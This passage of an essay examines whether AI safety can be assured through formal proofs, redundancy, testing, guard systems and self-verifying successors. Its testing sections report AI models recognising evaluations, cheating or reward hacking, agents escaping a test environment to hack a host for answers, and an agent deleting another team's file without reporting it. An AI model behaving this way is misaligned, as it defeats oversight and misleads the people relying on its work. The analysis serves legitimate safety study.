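The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed rolling funding for cybersecurity work still open in September 2026, and the menu on ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still marked the programme as open in early December. The programme has moved towards problems with clear specifications. It no longer depends on anyone putting powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, so it will not test the original proposal.

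Proofs for such problems are starting to take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such work used to take experts years. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. Part of the programme therefore studies how to find hidden assumptions, and how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks.

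### Objections from the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both proposals. He objected mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers of AI are in the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a transistor might fail during the descent.

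According to figures Dickson cited, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent, which would be worthwhile but would not make a mission safe.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argued that science has no complete set of rules for predicting what a new virus would do to a person, and that a precise prediction would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, and at that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion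 terabytes.

One commenter thought this unfair, because the 2024 proposal requires less. It mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would need only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine never produces any of them. Engineers could probably prove that. But a list of known pathogens does not include a virus that an AI has just invented, and a customer might order a forbidden sequence in pieces from several suppliers. This specification is therefore too narrow to stop the attack in Tegmark and Omohundro's example.

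Omohundro replied that science does have a complete set of rules for everyday phenomena. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the established theories of the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. Each branch of engineering has its own formal models, based on experiments and this physics, and researchers have started to translate some of them into Lean.

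Other participants then argued about whether physics can predict how water freezes. One doubted that anybody could do this in detail from particle physics without having observed freezing, and said that in practice engineers rely on measurements and build in large margins to suppress the effects they cannot model. Another thought that an exact simulation, on an impossibly powerful computer, would give the right freezing point, and that physicists usually know what each of their approximations leaves out. But even the second participant probably agreed that this would not make formal verification workable. Even if the laws of physics are complete, nobody can yet turn them into a proof about a virus and a human body.

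Omohundro's better argument was that engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are possible, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. Yudkowsky made the same point about chips and bridges. The argument works well for locks, processors and operating systems, where a designer can leave out whatever is hard to analyse, but it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody can redesign for easy verification.

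Dickson also objected to the word "guarantee". Engineers can only estimate how likely a drone is to crash, usually more from past experience than from theory. He thought an estimate that a synthesiser would produce a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time was much less interesting than a guarantee that it never would. The criticism fits *Provably safe systems*, which promises that an AI will be unable to do "what's provably impossible". It fits the 2024 framework less well, since that openly accepts limits on the probability of harm. However, as Ord and colleagues' argument shows, a very low limit is a poor guide to the real risk if the world model has a much larger chance of being badly wrong.

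Another problem is showing that a proof applies to the machine being used. That machine could have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it. Dickson concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. Ammann lists this problem among the open problems of ARIA's programme, and suggests that cryptography and secure hardware could help people confirm which system a proof covers, even if they do not trust one another.

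Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with modelling the world, and Claude's work on the 123 libraries fits this. Omohundro had hoped that AI would soon design whole systems and their proofs quickly and cheaply.

When questioned, Omohundro described a narrower aim than proving that an advanced AI behaves safely. He wanted infrastructure that could withstand attack by AI, especially the hardware AI runs on, so that people could control how much computing power an AI had and whether it could copy itself. A participant pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure, hidden underground or away from Earth. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said the greatest danger would come before all AI systems ran on proven infrastructure.

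### A harmless program and somebody else's database

Another commenter showed that the specification problem remains even if the physical world is left out. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other computers on the internet. One of them runs an old version of MySQL, a common database system, with a bug that nobody has found. A certain series of requests triggers the bug and destroys the data, although each request is harmless by itself.

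Engineers want to prove that the program never does this. They could try several specifications:

- **The program never sends anything.** They could prove this easily, but the program would be useless.
- **The program sends only requests that the database's manual allows.** They could prove this too, but every request in the damaging series is allowed.
- **The program never sends a series of requests that damages any database it can reach.** This is what they want. To prove it, they would need the exact code of every such database, the data in it and the requests that other people are sending at the same time.

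The main obstacle is that nobody has a full description of the computers at the other end. The number of possible series of requests is less of a problem. With 100 kinds of request, there are 10²⁰ different series of ten, far too many to test, but a single proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, as the lift proof does for every cycle.

The commenter was optimistic about proving that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack. Such a proof concerns the program's own behaviour, which its designers control. To prove that the program threatens nothing else, they would also have to describe every way the rest of the world can break. Such a description could at least exist for software, because a database, for example, is a fixed piece of code. The commenter thought the task would be much harder for DNA and human biology.

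Engineers could instead verify the database, proving that no series of requests can damage its data. They would then not need to prove anything about the programs that use it. This is in effect Omohundro's plan for infrastructure, which is why he wants to replace so much of it. But as long as any vulnerable systems remain, an AI can look for them.

### The record of provable security

Cryptographers have tried for almost half a century to prove systems secure against intelligent opponents. They have an advantage over anyone who wants to specify friendliness, because their goals are fairly clear and their systems consist almost entirely of mathematics.

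Even so, the attack that Rabin left out of his definition of security uses his own proof. To encrypt a message, which is a number, the sender squares it, divides by a public number n and keeps the remainder. The number n is the product of two secret primes. Only someone who knows the primes can easily undo the squaring. Rabin proved that anyone who can undo it can also find the primes. With n = 77, the argument runs as follows:

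1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 on division by 77.
2. Ask for a number whose square leaves the remainder 23. Four numbers below 77 qualify: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. Suppose the answer is 45. Subtract the original number, which gives 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the secret primes are 7 and 11.

An answer of 32 works equally well, but an answer of 10 or 67 is no use. Whoever answers cannot tell which of the four numbers the questioner started with, so each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9 per cent.

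Rabin concluded that a program able to answer the question in step 2 could also factor n, so if factoring is too hard for any program, no such program can exist. But the owner of the secret primes can answer the question. Rivest saw that an attacker who tricks the owner into decrypting 23 can follow the same three steps and find the primes. Rabin's definition covered only attackers who have nothing but the public number and the encrypted message, while real attackers can also talk to their victims.

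MIRI gives other examples of information that a formal definition left out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers have measured the electricity a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it handles a secret key, and mathematical descriptions of encryption systems usually leave out both.

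Security proofs also depend on the unproven assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Rabin's theorem assumes that factoring is hard. Large quantum computers could factor quickly, so cryptographers have developed newer systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The American standards agency NIST has adopted two of these systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their security depends on certain lattice problems being hard, even when the lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the systems more efficient.

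On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these structured-lattice problems. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that its cost grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. Cryptographers had expected the cost of any attack to grow much faster. An invented example shows why this need not endanger systems already in use. Suppose that n is the size of the problem, that the best old attack takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and that a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³:

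| Size of problem (n) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

The new attack is better than the old one only for very large problems. At a size of 512 or 1,024, it is far worse than the old attack, which is already hopeless at those sizes.

The real attack is in a similar position, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of cryptographers. It needs a large quantum computer, and against ML-KEM and ML-DSA it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto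 (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that it weakens the mathematics behind the two standards only slightly.

The panel still takes the result seriously. It expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It also notes that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. A premise that looked safe is now more doubtful, and so are the conclusions that depend on it, though no one has found a mistake in a security proof here.

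Other schemes have fared worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems.

CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they can support. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. This advice is sensible because the schemes' assumptions are public and exact, so researchers can spend years attacking them and may find a weakness before a criminal does. The assumption that a world model includes every way an AI could harm people is much harder to examine in advance, and people might discover that it is false only after an AI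 has harmed someone.

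## Whether redundancy and testing can do for AI what they do for hardware

If nobody can state friendliness precisely enough to prove it, developers could still try to make AI systems dependable the way engineers do with hardware, by running several systems side by side and testing them heavily. Triple redundancy works for hardware under two conditions. The copies must fail almost independently, so that two are rarely wrong at the same time. There must also be a single right answer, such as the sum of two numbers, that every working copy gives, so that a majority vote can identify it.

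Hardware failures caused by worn parts and stray particles come close to being independent, as redundancy requires. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that for software "a similar conclusion is not immediate". Programs don't wear out, and extra copies cannot correct a design mistake they all share. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output.

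### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some engineers adopted the idea early. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These designs don't need a majority vote because they have a safe state to fall back on, but they don't protect against both programs making the same mistake.

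*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment to find out how often that happens. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

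Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at the rates observed, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together in two of the tests. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Another Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two California programs also failed on all 71.

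One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

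About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. If some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, people working alone will make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had described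 it inaccurately.

### The same job with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems. Five coding systems, running 23 models between them, tried to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages gave little protection, since 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

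The most common mistake was in how the program decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI systems calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the correct answer is yes, but a program with this fault answers no.

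Ron and colleagues then had the programs vote in every group of three. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That is a worthwhile gain, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, a typical group would have failed less than once in a million tests.

More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other two members of a group could outvote it, and no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but it did little to correct the circle mistake, which more than one program had made. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, probably because two of their three members had made that mistake.

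### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

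A vote among models can even be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

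*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

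k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers, and φ was 0.391, so it was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

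Agreement between models is still useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can be a better check on reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. But the paper describes problems on which all four of its models gave the same wrong answer. In one, they all gave an energy per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, when the expected answer was per gram. Adding more models with the same tendency would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

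### Three checkers with a blind spot

Suppose a developer uses three AI models to check the work of another, and each misses 1 per cent of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they all miss the same flaws because of a shared blind spot, the probability is 1 per cent, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

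Intermediate cases are much closer to 1 per cent than to one in a million. Let s be the share of each checker's misses that fall in the common blind spot, and suppose that the other misses are independent. A flaw then gets past all three with a probability of about 0.01s + (0.01(1 − s))³:

| Share of misses in the common blind spot (s) | Chance that all three miss a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
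| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Extra checkers reduce only the second term. If s is 10 per cent, a hundred checkers would still miss about one flaw in 1,000.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they miss flaws with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a flaw with probability

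p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, using signals inside each model to read off its verdict. With one method of reading the signals, ρ was 0.36 on average for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For checkers that each miss 1 per cent of flaws, a correlation of 0.26 gives a joint miss rate of 0.01² + 0.26 × 0.0099, or about 0.27 per cent. That is 27 times the rate for independent checkers. (The tested models made far more errors than 1 per cent, so the correlation might be different for better checkers.)

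In practice, choosing models from different families helped very little, and the models' accuracy mattered more. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two from different families.

AI systems that work together can also cause each other's failures. A flipped bit in one chip doesn't make the next chip more likely to err, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking spreads between AI agents. An agent reward hacks, or cheats, when it passes an automated check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In another experiment, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.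 A developer who wants agents to check one another would therefore have to limit what they see of each other's work.

### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can achieve very high reliability with language models when a task meets both conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right would typically make a mistake within the first thousand or so.

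Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, they gave a small language model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They repeated the question until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then used that answer in the next step. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

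Suppose each vote is independent and right with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer.

1. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones.
2. Replace every right vote with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a right one. The new series ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead.
3. The new series is less likely than the original by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ.
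4. This is true of every such series, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

With p = 0.999, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that the whole solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Error correction keeps small risks from compounding here, as von Neumann's majority voting did in circuits. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

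All the votes came from the same model, so shared errors could have ruined the result, but they were rare. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

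The formula also shows that voting makes errors more likely at any step where the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the error rate to 77 per cent. One such step among the million would probably have spoiled the solution.

### Why a vote cannot settle whether an action was friendly

The strategy determines exactly one right answer for each move in the puzzle, and a short ordinary program can calculate it. Meyerson and colleagues used these known answers to measure the model's accuracy on a sample of moves before starting the full run, so they knew that voting would favour the right answer and how large a lead they needed. Nobody has a list of right answers to the question "Was this action friendly?", so nobody can measure a model's accuracy on it in the same way.

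Counting votes is also harder. The system counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, which is easy to check for the position of a disc. Two accounts of what would be good for a patient rarely match word for word, so a person or another model must decide whether they agree, and that judge could also make mistakes.

In Kohli's experiment, the models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. People often disagree about such cases, so Kohli counted the answer that most of 100 people had given as correct. For a question about values, a panel of models might at best reproduce the majority opinion of people. That could be useful, but the majority could be wrong. A hardware voter doesn't have this problem with a sum like 2 + 2, because the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion.

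Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful action. For example, a series of database requests can destroy somebody's data even if each request is permitted, and a vote on each one would approve them all. The puzzle doesn't have this problem, because a series of correct moves always solves it. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps improve safety, because each agent sees little, has a narrow job, and is easier to confine and audit. This is a good reason to divide work where possible, but somebody still has to judge the plan that the steps carry out.

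Testers who don't have the right answer can still catch some errors by checking whether a model is consistent. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a tester can see this without knowing any arithmetic. Like a parity bit, the check reveals an error without locating it. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But the check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. It would also miss an AI system with consistent but harmful goals.

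### How many trials a rare failure needs

Developers could test a system until they are satisfied that it is reliable, without asking why it is. To calculate how much assurance testing can provide, suppose that the system fails each trial independently with probability p.

1. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn).
2. For 95 per cent confidence, testers rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline case is e^(−pn) = 0.05.
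3. Taking logarithms gives pn = ln 20, which is about 3.
4. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that p is no more than about 3/n.

For each of the 27 AI-written programs that passed a million tests, the results show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million.

To support a claim that a system meets the aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines about 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, any change to the software also restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one did not, and AI developers often replace a model within months.

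Hardware engineers avoid this problem by testing parts individually and calculating how rarely they fail together. They can confirm with about 30,000 hours of testing that a flight computer fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, then calculate the rate for two computers failing together. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently. Engineers would need 300 million hours to confirm by testing alone that two programs fail together no more than once in 100 million hours.

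Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, whether engineers use one program or several. Experiments cannot confirm that separate versions fail independently at the low failure rates such software requires, and other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

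### When the system can recognise a test

The rule of 3/n also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. A chip adds two numbers the same way whether or not an engineer is checking, but a capable AI model might detect from its instructions that it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 99.9 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in about one test in a million. If they run 100,000 trials, they will probably see none and conclude that the rate is below three in 100,000, when the true rate is more than 30 times as high. More trials of the same kind would not help, just as a longer record would not restore the martingale proposal's guarantee if the estimated odds were consistently wrong.

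Models can also spoil a test by cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. Cheating can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

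Testers can make cheating easier to detect by planting known opportunities to cheat, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does in programming tasks. A program can then record automatically whether a model took one. This restores a known right answer, so the tester doesn't have to rely on people or AI judges to recognise a cheat. However, the method measures only the planted cheats, and a model that noticed the trap might avoid it.

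### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

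Gray Swan put the scenarios together to measure cheating, so although it describes the tasks as ordinary, these figures are not rates for everyday use. Most cheats are far less serious than an air crash, but the figures are still useful for scale. At 0.8 per cent per run, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 such runs. Aviation's limit is one in a billion per hour. Hours and runs are different units, but no choice of unit would close a gap that large.

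The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably. But a model may also score low partly because it recognises the tests, and the score alone can't rule this out.

### Guards around an untrusted system

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the same limits on testing. They note that engineers justify failure rates near one in a billion by combining tests with an almost complete understanding of how a system works. They consider that understanding infeasible for AI at present, because a model's behaviour comes from training and developers cannot follow its inner workings in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

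Their alternative is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. The AI in a car might choose the speed, for example, while a separate guard brakes whenever the car comes too close to an obstacle. A guard may also use some AI, with a simpler guard behind it, and so on down to a last layer that engineers can check by conventional means.

This design uses testing and proof where each is strongest. About 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous proposal can support the claim that the AI proposes a dangerous action no more than once in 1,000 hours. If that holds and the guard misses only one dangerous action in a million, a dangerous action gets through no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers might justify the guard's much stricter figure partly by proof, since a simple guard has a clear specification.

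The multiplication again assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings, and such a guard might overlook the same pedestrian as the system it guards. An AI that searched for actions the guard would allow could also make the guard's misses far more common than one in a million. And a guard can stop only what it can recognise as dangerous. It is easier to recognise that a car is about to hit a wall than that a chatbot's advice is dangerous.

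Bloomfield and Rushby's last line of defence is resilience, the ability to recover from a failure and adapt. They accept that resilience does not directly apply to systems whose failure would be irreversible. For those systems, they suggest watching for near misses so that people can impose controls before the technology reaches a critical stage.

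## Whether an AI can prove that its successor is safe

Yudkowsky wanted each version of a self-modifying AI to prove that the next one is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), he and Marcello Herreshoff tried to state exactly how an AI would do this. They found that an AI reasoning in an ordinary logical theory cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

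### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Suppose that a theory T includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list T's axioms. Logicians can number the proofs in T, so statements about proofs become statements about numbers, and T can prove some facts about its own proofs.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T does not prove it. If T proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and therefore that G is false, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove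 G and so be inconsistent.

Martin Löb extended the result in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. It follows from Gödel's theorem in five steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T and call the larger theory T*. By step 1, T* proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. This reasoning also works inside T*, so T* proves that T* is consistent.
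4. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts the axioms of T, which means that T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove, for an open question P, that any proof of P in T would be correct, unless T can also prove P.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagined an agent that takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the agent's goal or change nothing important. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

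If the agent could predict what its successor would do, it could check each action itself. But it cannot predict a more capable successor in detail, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. The agent must therefore reason about all of the successor's possible actions together:

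1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. It wants to conclude that every action the successor takes will be safe.
3. To get there, it needs a trust principle: for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle only if T already proves that every possible action is safe. An agent using such a theory would approve any action. An agent using a more sensible theory cannot prove the principle, so it will not build the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

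Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in a slightly different design. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests other actions, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. If the agent's theory contained the trust principle for itself, every action would be provably at least as good as the fallback, and the agent would accept any suggestion.

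The obstacle arises even when there is little reason to doubt T. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, and would accept a theorem proved from it. But an agent confined to ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

### A chain that runs down

A stronger theory can contain the trust principle for a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, the seventh rewrite produces an agent that uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite.

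Designers could instead start a billion levels up, which would cover the billion changes in Yudkowsky's illustration. They could even start at an infinite level, since logicians have a way of numbering these. The number of rewrites would still be finite, because every descending sequence of such levels ends after a finite number of steps.

Each version is also unable to prove some theorems that the previous version could. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. For any particular height of hydra, ordinary arithmetic proves that the player will win whatever strategy they choose. It cannot prove this for all heights at once, but the theory one level up can. A practical AI might never need such theorems, so this loss is a less serious objection than the limit on rewrites.

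### Ways round the obstacle

An agent cannot safely avoid the trust principle by adopting the looser rule that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Under this rule, any action that T proves acceptable is acceptable by definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, however dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two methods that avoid this kind of collapse. One uses an ascending chain of theories, in which T₀ contains the trust principle for T₁, T₁ contains it for T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version fails because adding one to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ can prove the trust principle for itself and becomes inconsistent.

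They repaired the chain by adding a condition. Theory number n applies the trust principle to the next theory only if n is not the code number of a proof that set theory contains a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the condition is true for every n, and an agent can confirm it for any particular n by calculation. The collapse is avoided because the theory cannot prove that the condition is true for all n. However, each theory proves that the condition fails for some n, so an agent using it would falsely believe that set theory is inconsistent.

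The other method adds an unknown number k to the theory. If k is greater than zero, anything the theory proves is true once k − 1 replaces k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. The axioms don't fix the value of k, and people outside the system can suppose it is as large as they like. But it is unclear what k would mean to the agent, or why a rational agent should believe statements about it. Both methods show that the mathematics is possible, but neither is a realistic design for an AI.

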